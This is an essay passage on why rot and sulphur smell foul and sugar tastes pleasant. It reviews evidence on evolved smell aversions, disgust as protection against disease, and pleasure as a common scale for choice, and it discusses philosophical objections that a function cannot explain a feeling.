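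Williams and Ringsdorf connect sulphur with fire as part of a wider theory. Reactive molecules in the air, called hydroxyl radicals, destroy some odours within minutes or hours and others much more slowly. A short-lived odour fades quickly with distance, so an animal can use it to find the source and benefits from smelling it at low concentrations. The theory therefore predicts lower odour thresholds for compounds that disappear sooner. Williams and Ringsdorf found this pattern in most chemical families, including sulphur compounds. Diacetyl, which people smell at very low concentrations, fits the pattern because sunlight breaks it down in about eight minutes. It had looked like an exception because it would last 47 days if only hydroxyl radicals destroyed it.

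This is weak support for the idea that sulphur's smell evolved to warn of fire. The pattern holds within each chemical family, so it doesn't explain why people are more sensitive to sulphur compounds as a group than to any other group. Compounds that react readily in air may also bind readily to receptors, which could produce the same pattern without any selection. Dimethyl disulphide, which rotting meat gives off, was harder to smell than the theory predicted. Williams and Ringsdorf reply that people judge meat from close up, where reactions in the air hardly matter. That is reasonable, but it means the theory explains little about the smell of rot.

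Decay and chemistry seem to me the more likely explanations on this evidence, and both could be true. Sensitivity to thiols may have begun as a by-product of copper binding, and selection may then have preserved it in animals that benefited from noticing rot.

None of these explanations shows that we evolved to dislike sulphur, because an animal can be extremely sensitive to a smell and still enjoy it. The sulphur compound furfurylthiol gives roasted coffee much of its aroma, several other thiols contribute to the smell of tropical fruit, and many people enjoy strongly sulphurous foods. Evidence for an evolved aversion has to come from how animals respond to smells, particularly from responses they haven't learned.

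### Inborn avoidance in mice

In 2007 Ko Kobayakawa, Hitoshi Sakano and colleagues found that mice avoid some smells through different nerve connections from the ones they use to learn about smells. Smell neurons run from the lining of the nose to the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain, where fibres from neurons with the same receptor gather into small clusters called glomeruli. The researchers bred mice in which a toxin gene killed the neurons in the upper part of the nasal lining, which left the upper part of the bulb without glomeruli.

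Normal mice avoid the smell of spoiled food and show fear of trimethylthiazoline, a sulphur compound associated with foxes. The altered mice did neither, but the researchers could still train them to avoid the same smells using their remaining glomeruli, so they had not lost the ability to smell these compounds. The mouse's nose therefore sends information about the same smell along at least two routes, one that triggers avoidance without training and another that supports learning.

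Killing the neurons in a whole region removes many receptors at once, so this experiment could not show which ones mattered. In 2013 Adam Dewan, Thomas Bozza and colleagues removed the gene for a single receptor, TAAR4. The mice stopped avoiding predator urine and low concentrations of phenylethylamine, which is plentiful in the urine of many meat-eaters. A year later Cory Root, Richard Axel and colleagues studied an area further along the pathway, the cortical amygdala. They gave a light-sensitive protein to the neurons there that had responded to the fox odour. When they later shone light on those neurons, the mice behaved as though the odour were present.

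This is similar to what Peng and colleagues found by shining light on the taste cortex, and it supports the same conclusion, that selection can wire animals to avoid a smell before they have ever had a bad meal. The closest human evidence is young children's reactions to smells, which are hard to interpret.

### The same smell in different species

If aversions evolved because certain smells signalled danger, species for which a smell signals something else should react differently to it. Trimethylamine smells of rotten fish to people, and rats avoid it, but Qian Li, Stephen Liberles and colleagues reported in 2013 that mice are attracted to it. Gut bacteria make trimethylamine from food, and in most mammals a liver enzyme converts it into an odourless compound. Male mice make less of this enzyme from puberty, so their urine contains a lot of trimethylamine. Mice without the receptor TAAR5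 were not attracted to the smell. Humans also detect it with TAAR5, according to Liegenfeld and colleagues, so the reaction must depend on what the brain does with the signal as well as on the receptor.

MTMT, the sulphur compound that mOR244-3 detects, attracts female mice, and adding it to male urine makes the urine more attractive to them. Some insects like the smell of rot itself. Blowflies lay their eggs on dead animals, and in 2002 Marcus Stensmyr and colleagues found that the flowers of a Mediterranean plant, the dead-horse arum, give off the same sulphur compounds as a carcass. The flies visit the flowers and spread the pollen.

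When insects chew their leaves, mustard plants release isothiocyanates, the sulphur compounds that also give wasabi its sting. In *Odorant receptors mediating avoidance of toxic mustard oils in Drosophila melanogaster*, Matsunaga, Reisenman and colleagues (2025) exposed common fruit flies to the vapour of one of these, allyl isothiocyanate. At higher concentrations, most of the flies stopped moving within ten minutes. Given a choice between two tubes, flies avoided the one with the vapour. Flies that lacked the receptor Or42a began to avoid it only after more than half an hour, when they may have been tasting residue on the glass.

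A related fly, *Scaptomyza flava*, lives on mustard plants, and its larvae tunnel through the leaves. It has three extra copies of the Or42a gene side by side, which together detect a wide range of isothiocyanates. The fruit fly's single receptor detects only one of the isothiocyanates tested. Two changes in the protein were enough to shift its sensitivity from fruit odours toward isothiocyanates. The receptors probably help *S. flava* find food by a smell that repels the fruit fly. Matsunaga and colleagues measured the receptors' sensitivity, not how much *S. flava* liked the smell.

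The fruit fly's receptor Or42a also shows a difference between smell and taste. In mice, activating sweet taste cells produced attraction whatever chemical activated them. In fruit flies, Or42a helps to drive both avoidance of allyl isothiocyanate, a mustard compound, and attraction to gamma-hexalactone, a harmless fruit odour. Allyl isothiocyanate also activates neurons with the receptor Or7a, and flies without Or7a were less averse to it. Gamma-hexalactone also activates neurons with the receptor Or35a, and flies without Or35a were no longer attracted to it. Whether a smell attracts or repels a fly can therefore depend on the combination of receptors it activates, so a single receptor need not always produce attraction or always produce avoidance.

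### Predicting pleasantness from a molecule

Species differences show that no molecule is foul in itself, but within one species a molecule's structure may still predict how pleasant it smells. Rehan Khan, Noam Sobel and colleagues tested this on people in 2007. They described 1,565 odorous molecules by 1,513 physical and chemical properties and calculated the single scale along which the molecules varied most. For 144 odours, position on this scale correlated with pleasantness at *r* = 0.49, which means it accounted for about a quarter of the differences in pleasantness. One of the properties that contributed most to the scale was the number of atoms other than hydrogen, a simple measure of size.

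Zarzo (2011), in *Hedonic Judgments of Chemical Compounds Are Correlated with Molecular Size*, looked for simple rules to predict how pleasant a compound smells, using five sets of between 45 and 143 compounds. Larger molecules that contain oxygen tended to smell pleasant, while sulphur compounds and carboxylic acids, such as butyric acid, tended to smell unpleasant. Formulas using a few such features accounted for between 46 and 71 per cent of the differences in pleasantness, depending on the set. By these rules, hydrogen sulphide should smell unpleasant, because it is a small molecule that contains sulphur and no oxygen.

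For some compounds Zarzo had no direct ratings and estimated pleasantness from the words people used. Benzyl acetate, for instance, smelled "fruity" to 36 per cent of one panel and "sweet" to 8 per cent. A different panel rated those words 2.23 and 2.03 on a scale from −4 to 4, so the estimate for benzyl acetate was their weighted average:

(2.23 × 36 + 2.03 × 8) / 44 ≈ 2.19

The two measures correlated at 0.82 for the 51 compounds that also had direct ratings, so the method is reasonable. But it lets people's opinions of fruit and sweetness affect the score.

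Smells are not pleasant or unpleasant at random, since pleasantness is linked to molecular structure, but this link could come from evolution or experience. Zarzo takes it as a sign that our reactions to smells are partly inborn, but it would also exist if we learned all of them. The esters in ripe fruit contain oxygen, and rotting meat gives off sulphur compounds, so someone who learned to like fruit and dislike rot would end up preferring molecules with oxygen to those with sulphur.

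### Disgust as protection against disease

People avoid the smell of rot, and they also refuse to touch rotten things or eat food that has touched them. In 1987, Paul Rozin and April Fallon defined disgust as revulsion at the prospect of taking an offensive object into the mouth, and added that such objects contaminate food they touch. Quinine is distasteful but not disgusting, since people don't mind drinking from a washed glass that once held it. Many people will refuse a drink that has had a dead cockroach in it, even if they know the insect was sterile. Rozin and Fallon thought that disgust grew out of the rejection of bad-tasting food, and that culture did much to determine what people find disgusting.

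Valerie Curtis and colleagues argue that disgust evolved because it kept people away from things that carry infection, such as faeces, pus, spoiled meat and sick people. This would explain why people avoid things that something disgusting has touched, since bacteria are invisible and spread by contact. In 2004 Curtis and colleagues reported an internet survey in which about 40,000 people rated photographs. Some came in pairs that differed mainly in how strongly they suggested disease, such as a plate of liquid that looked like a bodily fluid and a plate of blue liquid. People found the version that suggested disease more disgusting. The survey could not show that disgust prevents illness, however, because the participants chose to take part and only rated pictures on a screen.

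In 2013, Joshua Tybur, Debra Lieberman and colleagues proposed that disgust at possible infection has a different function from sexual and moral disgust. They suggested that the mind first uses cues such as smell and appearance to estimate how likely something is to carry disease, then weighs that estimate against what the person stands to gain from contact. A starving person should therefore tolerate worse food than a well-fed one, and a parent should tolerate a great deal from their child. In a 2006 study by Trevor Case and colleagues, mothers sniffed dirty nappies without seeing them. They found their own baby's less disgusting than another baby's, even when the researchers had switched the labels. That result fits the theory, but mothers may simply get used to a smell they meet every day.

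The most direct test is whether people who feel more disgust catch fewer infections. In 2021, Tara Cepon-Robins and colleagues reported a test of this among the Shuar, an Indigenous people of Ecuador. They studied 75 people aged 5 to 59, from 28 households in three communities where infection was common. They asked participants how disgusting they found various sources of infection, measured signs of immune activity in their blood, and checked for intestinal worms. People who were more easily disgusted had markedly lower levels of the blood markers associated with bacterial and viral infection. The association with worms was weaker and seemed to reflect differences in living conditions.

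The theory predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations. The Shuar communities were becoming more involved in the market economy, and households with better floors, water and toilets may have had fewer infections and also become less used to dirt. The researchers measured disgust and infection at the same time, so they could not tell which came first. Their sample of 75 people in 28 households was also small for separating causes. A 2014 study in rural Bangladesh by Mícheál de Barra, Curtis and a colleague found no association between disgust sensitivity and health. It relied on reports of illness instead of blood tests, which may be why the results differ.

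Where infection is hard to avoid, strong disgust may also do more harm than good, since a farmer who can't bear mud or manure can't farm. Cepon-Robins and colleagues found that people who relied more on the market and had more chance to avoid infection were more easily disgusted. They suggest that people adjust their disgust to what they can practically avoid. This would make sense if disgust evolved as a defence that also has drawbacks. Similarly, mammals with fewer alternatives to bitter leaves seem to be less sensitive to bitterness.

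## Pleasure as a signal that guides choice

The wiring of taste and smell can make an animal accept sugar and avoid rot, but animals often have several needs at once. An animal may be hungry and thirsty with food and water in opposite directions, or see ripe fruit where a predator hunts. Hunger, thirst, danger and tiredness have no obvious common unit, yet the animal has to weigh them against each other.

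Some scientists and philosophers think that pleasure and displeasure let an animal compare options such as eating, drinking, resting and escaping, because each feels good or bad to some degree. On this theory, the pleasantness of a banana affects what the animal does next, so natural selection could have favoured the pleasantness itself. The theory goes further than the experiments on taste cells, which measured what mice did but not whether a feeling played any part.

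### Sugar that stops tasting good

Much of the evidence comes from the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who set out the theory in *Pleasure* (1991) after two decades of experiments. In the best known of these, fasting volunteers tasted a sugar solution and rated it as pleasant, but after drinking a large dose of glucose they rated the same solution as unpleasant. Cabanac called this alliesthesia, from Greek roots meaning "changed sensation".

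Bedard (1989) notes that a glucose load makes glucose less pleasant without changing people's liking for salt. If the volunteers had simply felt bloated or sick, other tastes should have become less pleasant too. The effect also depends on the body's longer-term reserves. In 1971 Cabanac and two colleagues reported that after people had lost weight by dieting, a dose of glucose no longer made glucose less pleasant.

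Temperature works in a similar way. A chilled person enjoys warmth on the skin and an overheated person enjoys cold, and both pleasures fade once the body returns to normal temperature. When researchers asked volunteers to choose the skin temperature that felt best, their choices followed nearly the same equations as their shivering and sweating.

If pleasure evolved to guide behaviour, we would expect an animal's liking for sugar to fall as it eats, so that it stops when full. An animal with a fixed liking would go on eating. The ratings show that pleasure closely follows the body's needs, but they don't yet show that pleasure makes people stop eating.

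### One scale for different needs

Cabanac also claims that people add up pleasures and displeasures from different sources and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a walk through the cold gives someone 3 units of displeasure and the meal at the end gives 5 units of pleasure. The person wouldn't take the walk for its own sake, but the walk and the meal together leave them 2 units better off.

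Cabanac tested this on 12 volunteers by setting the pleasure of a video game against the discomfort of a cold room. The volunteers first rated the game and the cold separately, over sessions of up to an hour. He used these ratings to predict when each person's discomfort would outweigh their enjoyment. The volunteers then played the game in the cold room and left when they wanted to. The predicted times ranged from five minutes to more than an hour, and they correlated with the actual times at about 0.98. People stayed a few minutes longer than predicted, which Cabanac attributes to the time they needed to decide.

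In another experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill and rated combinations of slope and room temperature. When they later controlled the temperature themselves, they chose a cold room for a steep slope and a milder one for level ground. These choices were close to the combinations they had rated highest.

Rats make similar trade-offs. Cabanac and a colleague kept rats in a warm shelter with as much ordinary food as they could eat during a daily two-hour meal. Once a week, the rats could also get much tastier food by running 16 metres through a maze at −15°C. They made repeated trips, ate quickly and rushed back to warm up, and some got half of that day's nutrients this way. They rubbed their ears in the cold, and some had frostbite on their ears and tails. When the food was less tasty, they made only one or two trips.

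The rats didn't need the extra food, so hunger alone doesn't explain why they risked frostbite. Cabanac proposes that the pleasure of the food outweighed the displeasure of the cold. But rats can't report how much pleasure they feel, and they would have behaved the same way if an unconscious process in the brain had weighed the food against the cold.

Cabanac argues that a single scale of pleasure is also more practical than fixed reactions, which would require an enormous number of rules to cover every mixture of hunger, cold, thirst and danger. He compares pleasure to a calculator's multiplication function, which is far simpler than storing the answer to every possible multiplication.

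### The first feelings

The philosopher Walter Veit uses the idea of a common scale to explain why feelings evolved. In *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour* (2024) he places their origin in the Cambrian period, around 540 million years ago, when animals were evolving more complicated bodies with new appendages. The new bodies could do many more things, which only helps an animal that chooses well between them. Unlike a plant, which can grow roots and leaves at the same time with its cells acting largely on their own, an animal can't forage and hide at once, so it has to judge whether it is more likely to starve or to meet a predator.

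Veit calls the challenges that a species must handle to survive and reproduce its "pathological complexity", because he regards failure to handle them as a biological kind of ill health. He thinks the first feelings were simple senses of good and bad, without any conscious sights or sounds, and that they evolved as a common scale for weighing these challenges against each other. He calls these first feeling animals "Benthamite creatures", after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who thought that pleasure and pain govern what we do. In his view, once animals had this scale, the advantages of more elaborate bodies outweighed the disadvantages, which would help to explain why so many new body forms appeared in the Cambrian.

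Fossils don't preserve feelings, so the case for this history is indirect. It depends on how badly early animals needed a common scale, and on whether that scale had to consist of feelings.

In 2022, Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry proposed the phenomenal worthiness hypothesis, which holds that experiences have value for those who have them, and that people and animals seek some things and avoid others because of that value. They asked why anyone would do anything if doing it made no difference to how they felt. On their account, a person or animal can compare different experiences because they all belong to the same subject.

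Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) develop the hypothesis further in *The value of consciousness*. Natural selection has shaped how all organisms behave, but Moncoucy and colleagues argue that some also act for reasons of their own, even when this harms them. For these organisms, a feeling can be a goal of behaviour as well as a cause of it. A person who orders dessert when full, or a diet drink for its taste, wants the experience and doesn't need the food. They conclude that the value of experience can't always be reduced to its value for survival.

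People seek pleasant experiences, but the same behaviour could arise if the brain were wired to pursue one of its own states. In the light experiments of Peng and colleagues, mice returned to a chamber where the only thing they had received was activation of their sweet field. They may have returned because it felt good, but they would have done the same if it had felt like nothing.

### A formula for the value of a bite

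Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned the link between reward and bodily need into mathematics in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Their model starts from set-points, the levels at which the body tries to keep quantities such as glucose, water and temperature. Drive, written *D*, measures how far the body is from all of them together. If *d*₁ is the distance from one set-point, *d*₂ the distance from another, and so on, then

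*D* = (*d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The reward from eating something is the drive before eating minus the drive after it. The numbers *n* and *m* set how sharply drive rises as the body moves away from its set-points. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, and only one need to consider, the fourth power followed by the square root makes drive equal to the square of the deficit. A bite worth 2 units then has these rewards:

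| Deficit before the bite | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same bite is worth nine times as much to a very hungry animal as to a slightly hungry one. It has negative value for an animal with no deficit, because it pushes the body past its set-point. Cabanac found this pattern in his volunteers' ratings of sugar.

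The formula also lets an animal compare needs. Suppose it has a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 4, and can take either a bite or a sip, each of which reduces the matching deficit by 2. The bite lowers drive from about 101.3 to 66.0, a reward of about 35. The sip lowers it only to about 100.1, a reward of about 1, so the animal should eat. If its water deficit were also 10, the reward for the bite would be only about 23, so thirst makes food less rewarding.

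Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks reward in this sense also keeps its body stable. Learning models usually count later rewards for less, by multiplying the reward at each further step by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

where *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The animal can't change *D*₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low. If γ were exactly 1, the rewards along the way would cancel out, and an animal that starved for a month and then recovered would score as well as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be part of the reason why animals prefer rewards sooner.

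An animal can't measure how a bite affects its body until it has digested the food, so in the model it uses taste to estimate the effect.

### A sudden taste for salt

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment showing how quickly bodily need can change what an animal wants. Rats learned that one lever appeared before sugar solution flowed into their mouths, and another before a solution much saltier than sea water. They approached the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever.

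The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, though no salt followed. If they had stored a bad value for the lever, they would have kept avoiding it until they learned otherwise. The drive formula explains the switch because it calculates the value of salt from the current state of the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same model to the brain's dopamine signals, whose response to salt also depends on whether the animal is short of sodium.

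It is less clear how the result bears on the theory that pleasure guides choice. The pleasure of tasting salt when short of sodium can't have caused the rats' change of behaviour, because they had not yet tasted salt in that state. Cabanac could reply that the lever itself, or the prospect of salt, now felt attractive. Berridge says the rats' "wanting" changed, by which he means a motivational process that can occur without conscious desire.

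### Choosing without feeling

The drive formula does not require feelings. The animal has to register its deficits, estimate how a bite will change them and compare the results, and a machine can do all three. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes artificial agents that learn to feed themselves by maximising this kind of reward.

The same doubt applies to the experiments on people. If a volunteer's ratings predict when they will leave a cold room, the feelings may have caused the choice, or an unconscious process may have caused both. Cabanac himself describes the adding up of pleasures as "hardly conscious". He also mentions that animals can acquire a food aversion during sleep or under anaesthesia, which suggests that they can learn a food is bad without feeling ill.

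Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger looked for unconscious liking in people. The philosopher Jeremy Pober describes two of their experiments in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*. In both, the researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for participants to notice, and participants reported no change in how they felt. In the first experiment, thirsty participants poured themselves more of a fruit drink than a comparison group did after happy faces, and less after angry ones. In the second, thirsty participants took a single sip and rated the drink as tastier and worth more money after happy faces than after angry ones.

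Pober concludes that positive or negative reactions can guide what people do even when people don't feel them. He adds that unseen facial expressions also affect the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and make the skin sweat. The faces therefore probably triggered an emotional reaction and not just a belief that the drink was good.

The experiments show that people can be unaware of what shapes their choices, but they are weaker evidence that liking can be unconscious. Participants who rated the drink as tastier may well have enjoyed it more, in which case the unseen faces changed their conscious pleasure in the drink but not their general mood. Mikhalevich notes that some philosophers also argue that a person can have a feeling without recognising it.

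Stronger evidence might come from animals and people without the parts of the brain that many scientists think consciousness requires. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported on rats whose brainstems they had surgically disconnected from the forebrain, which includes the cortex. When the researchers ran solutions into their mouths, these rats licked at sugar and gaped at quinine much as intact rats do. They also swallowed more after going without food than when full, so even a reaction that changes with hunger can work without the forebrain.

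Jacob Steiner saw similar reactions in infants born without most of the forebrain. They relaxed and sucked when given sweet drops and grimaced when given bitter ones, like the healthy newborns he had photographed.

Whether these reactions involve any feeling depends on which parts of the brain consciousness needs. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness. He described children with almost no cortex who stayed awake and alert, smiled and laughed, and preferred some people and sounds to others. If Merker is right, the infants may have enjoyed the sugar.

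Rats without a connected forebrain did lose some abilities that matter for the theory. They didn't look for food, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them. They didn't learn to reject a taste that had come before illness. In a 1986 study by Grill and colleagues, a shortage of sodium didn't make them accept more salt. A common scale ought to help with these tasks, so perhaps felt pleasure guides choice in the forebrain. But the operation removes much besides feeling, including most of the machinery for learning and planning, so we can't tell which loss was responsible.

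### Did unconscious valuation come first?

Pober accepts that early animals needed a common currency, but argues that felt pleasure is unlikely to have been the first one. If an unconscious system could do the same job with fewer resources, animals that had it should have outcompeted animals that used feelings.

Pober also doubts that feelings could have guided choice on their own, because a feeling lasts only as long as the animal has it. An early animal that felt bad, moved left and found food would gain little unless it stored the result for next time. In mammals, the brain's reward system stores these results. It compares the reward an animal expected with the one it got, and raises or lowers the stored value accordingly. People are not aware of these adjustments. Pober thinks that this system, or a simpler ancestor that stored values without updating them, evolved before any animal felt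 pleasure.

The point about storage is sound, but it shows only that feelings were not enough. The values that early animals stored could still have come from feelings. Pober replies that reward learning can work through unconscious liking, which makes the face experiments important to his case. He compares unconscious liking to blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess correctly about objects they say they can't see. The comparison also counts against him, because people with blindsight do much worse than people with normal sight, and they rarely act on the unseen object unless someone asks them to guess.

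Pober's point about the resources that feelings use is harder to assess. Veit draws the opposite conclusion from resource use because he thinks the brain structures behind consciousness need a lot of resources and that selection would have removed them if they were useless. Both arguments assume that feelings use extra resources, and Mikhalevich points out that there is no independent evidence for this yet. If pleasure is itself a process in the brain, as physicalists believe, the feeling uses no resources beyond those the process already uses.

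de Weerd (2025), in *As Above, so Below*, makes a more cautious criticism of Veit. He argues that the evolutionary evidence supports the claim that animals with complicated lives need some way of evaluating their options, whether or not consciousness is involved. That seems right about the Cambrian evidence, because new limbs and more choices would have created the same need in animals without feelings.

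### When valence and feeling are one trait

All these accounts must deal with Mikhalevich's point that selection for valence is selection for feeling only if the two are one trait. For the sake of argument, Mikhalevich counts features as one trait if selection favoured them for the same function, as it favoured the bones and feathers of a wing for flight. Whether selection favoured feeling then depends on how feeling is related to valence.

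| Relation between valence and feeling | Status of feeling |
|---|---|
| Every valenced state is also felt | An adaptation only if being felt helps valence to do its job |
| Valence produces feeling | A by-product |
| Feeling produces valence | An adaptation |
| Both contribute to one function, such as choosing between actions | An adaptation if selection favoured both for that function |

Feeling could therefore accompany every case of valence and still be a by-product, like the colour of the imaginary blue feathers. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit responds to a related worry from the philosopher Keith Frankish, who complained that Veit sometimes writes as though a private sensation pushes the animal to act. Veit answers that the feeling and the control state are identical. To feel bad is to be in a state that coordinates the whole animal's behaviour,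 and the feeling is what that state is like from the inside. If he is right, the comparison with blue feathers fails, because a bird could have wings of another colour, but nobody could remove the feeling and leave the state in place.

If Veit is right, he can also explain cases of valuation without feeling. He accepts that slugs and snails may evaluate things unconsciously, and he would want to see them trade one motive against another before crediting them with feelings. On this view, the decerebrate rat's gape at quinine could be an unfelt reaction in one part of the brain, while the intact rat's decision to brave the cold for better food would be felt. But Veit's identity claim assumes what he has to show, that the states that coordinate a whole animal are the felt ones. His answer deals much better with Frankish's worry about how feelings could have effects at all than it does with Pober.

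Another way to answer Pober is to find something that a conscious currency does better than an unconscious one, which Pober says Veit's case needs. Mikhalevich reports that Mahr and Fischer suggest one possibility: experiencing something as good or bad might let an animal learn about its value in ways that unfelt information would not. If so, animals should learn less, or differently, from things they can't feel. Animals can acquire food aversions under anaesthesia, which counts against this for one simple kind of learning but doesn't show whether an animal could weigh several needs against each other without feeling any of them.

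## The objection that a function does not explain a feeling

Suppose biologists could fully explain why people avoid rotten food. They would know every receptor that hydrogen sulphide activates, how the brain weighs the smell against hunger, and how all this helped our ancestors survive. Several philosophers think that even then nobody would know why the smell is foul to the person smelling it. They accept the biology, but argue that facts about what a brain does can't by themselves explain how anything feels.

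### Bats, heat and genes

*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) is the best-known early version of this objection. Nagel holds that an animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal. Bats find their way by the echoes of their own shrieks, and a scientist could learn exactly how this works without learning what it is like for the bat. Similarly, if a blowfly that lays its eggs on a carcass feels anything, we couldn't learn from a map of its receptors whether carrion smells delicious to it.

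Nagel thought experience differs from everything else that scientists study. Scientists usually understand a thing better by setting aside how it appears to us, so a chemist with no sense of smell could know all about hydrogen sulphide. But the foulness of the gas is a way it appears to someone, so a chemist who sets appearances aside can't explain the foulness.

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, called this problem the "explanatory gap". He compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Once physicists show how moving molecules expand mercury and make gases rise, nothing about heat itself is left to explain. The firing of C-fibres likewise explains how an injury makes someone pull away. But our idea of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing explains why it feels that way rather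 than some other way. Similarly, the chain from sugar receptor to reward pathway explains why someone takes a second bite of banana, but not why the first bite was pleasant.

Levine considered the reply that some facts have no explanation, and that the link between a brain state and its feeling may be one of them. Physicists, for example, measure the strength of gravity but can't derive it from anything deeper. He found this reply odd, because feelings appear only in highly organised things such as brains, and a physicalist should expect to explain such things through their parts.

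The gap also makes it hard to know which creatures share our feelings. Levine imagined aliens that act as if in pain but have hydraulic valves in place of nerves. Hummingbirds are a similar real case, since they detect sugar with their savoury receptor. Nectar may taste sweet to them, or savoury, or like nothing we know. Researchers can't tell which until they know what makes a brain state feel sweet.

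Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, put the point in terms of functions, meaning any causal roles in producing behaviour, whether or not natural selection favoured them. Anyone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information is confused if they complain that nobody has explained how it is a gene, because a gene is just something that does that job. But someone who accepts a full account of how people detect and avoid rot, and still asks why it smells foul, doesn't seem confused in the same way.

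Chalmers would therefore reject the comparison with life that Fitch and colleagues find encouraging. People who believed in a vital spark doubted that physical processes could do what living things do, such as reproduce, and their doubts faded when biologists showed how. Nobody in this dispute doubts that neurons can make an animal avoid rot, so learning more about how they do it doesn't explain why the smell feels bad.

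He accepts that studying the brain can explain the structure of experience. For example, quinine and caffeine probably taste alike because they set off the same cells. The biology explains this similarity well, but it doesn't explain why the taste they share is bitterness.

### The argument in four steps

For the smell of rotten food, the objection runs as follows.

1. A complete biological account describes how an animal detects rotten food, gives it a negative value and avoids it, and why selection favoured animals that did so.
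2. Everything in that account could be true of an animal that felt nothing, or of one that felt something different.
3. If an account fits a foul smell, a delightful smell and no experience at all equally well, it doesn't explain why the smell is foul.
4. So the biological account doesn't explain why the smell is foul.

One could object that step 3 is too strict, because a dropped cigarette can explain a forest fire even though most dropped cigarettes start no fire. But more facts of the same kind, such as dry grass and a strong wind, would show why this cigarette started one. Defenders of the argument say that no further fact about receptors, neurons or ancestors would show why the smell feels the way it does.

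Most of the dispute is about step 2, which mentions two possibilities. The first is an animal that does everything we do but feels nothing. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers uses this possibility to argue against evolutionary explanations in particular. He imagines a "zombie twin" who is physically identical to him but has no experience. The twin would avoid the same rotten eggs and leave the same number of descendants, so natural selection could not favour one over the other.

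Some people cannot take zombies seriously. Nagel allowed that anything complex enough to behave like a person might have to have experiences, though he added that nobody could discover this by analysing the concept of experience alone. People who reject zombies still need to answer the second possibility, an animal that feels something different.

### Swapping pleasure and displeasure

A hedonic inversion is an imagined case in which pleasure and displeasure are swapped while behaviour stays the same. A rotten egg would smell as pleasant to someone with this inversion as ripe fruit smells to us, yet they would wrinkle their nose, step back and say it is disgusting. Sugar would taste revolting to them, but they would still ask for more.

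This case concerns valence and supports the part of step 2 about feeling something different. We can make the same point about sensory identity by imagining someone to whom sugar tastes the way salt tastes to us. Levine's own example was a person to whom ripe apples look the colour that cucumbers look to others.

In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz use "hedonic inversion" for a different case, in which two people's experiences feel exactly alike although one is enjoying them and the other is miserable. They argue that this is impossible. The inversion discussed here is a difference in feeling without a difference in behaviour.

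An evolutionary explanation takes for granted which experiences go with which physical states. Suppose there are psychophysical laws, laws of nature that determine this pairing. Under the laws we seem to have, the brain states that make an animal avoid something feel bad, but under inverted laws the same states would feel good.

| Animals | Under our laws | Under inverted laws |
|---|---|---|
| Those that approach rot | Enjoy the smell, fall ill and leave few offspring | Find the smell foul, fall ill and leave few offspring |
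| Those that avoid rot | Find the smell foul and leave more offspring | Enjoy the smell and leave more offspring |

Selection favours animals that avoid rot whether avoidance goes with displeasure or with pleasure, and it has no influence on which of these laws holds. If avoidance goes with displeasure, selection explains why rot smells foul and fruit doesn't. *Psychophysical Harmony*, a paper that argues from the fit between feeling and behaviour to the existence of God, accepts the usual evolutionary explanation of pain on this condition. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* compares the condition to the existence of self-replicating life, which evolutionary explanations also have to assume. Chalmers argues that if an exact physical copy of him had appeared a million years ago, it would have been just as conscious as he is, so whatever connects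 brains to experience is not itself a product of evolution.

It isn't obvious that we can imagine the swap. Colours are easy to swap, because redness suits an apple no better than greenness does. But a person with inverted pleasures has to be revolted by every spoonful of sugar and keep eating it, with no urge to stop that affects their behaviour. Many people will suspect that disliking a taste includes wanting it to end, in which case the description contradicts itself. However, step 2 doesn't need a complete swap. It would be enough if the state that makes people eat sugar could have come with a neutral feeling, which is easier to imagine.

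One way to rule out even the neutral case is to define pleasure as a tendency to continue what one is doing. By that definition, anyone who keeps eating sugar enjoys it, whatever they feel. Pallies and Dietz object with the example of Amy, who has a wonderful day at an amusement park, and a twin whose experiences feel exactly like hers but who is disposed to end them. The definition implies that the twin is having a miserable day, which Pallies and Dietz find very hard to make sense of. The definition also seems to change the subject from how a day feels to what someone is inclined to do about it.

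### A gap in explanation or a gap in nature

Even if nobody can explain why a brain state feels foul, the feeling may still be physical, and neither Levine nor Nagel concluded that it isn't.

Levine was responding to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued against physicalism. Kripke held that if pain really is the firing of C-fibres, then neither could exist without the other, yet we seem able to imagine them apart. We also seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, but then we are really imagining something else that feels warm. We can't explain the pain case in the same way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Levine agreed that the two cases differ, but thought this showed only that we don't understand how pain is connected to the brain, not that physicalism is false.

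Nagel said that we have no idea how physicalism could be true, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that it is false. He imagined someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, and finds a butterfly there weeks later. That person has good reason to think the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be.

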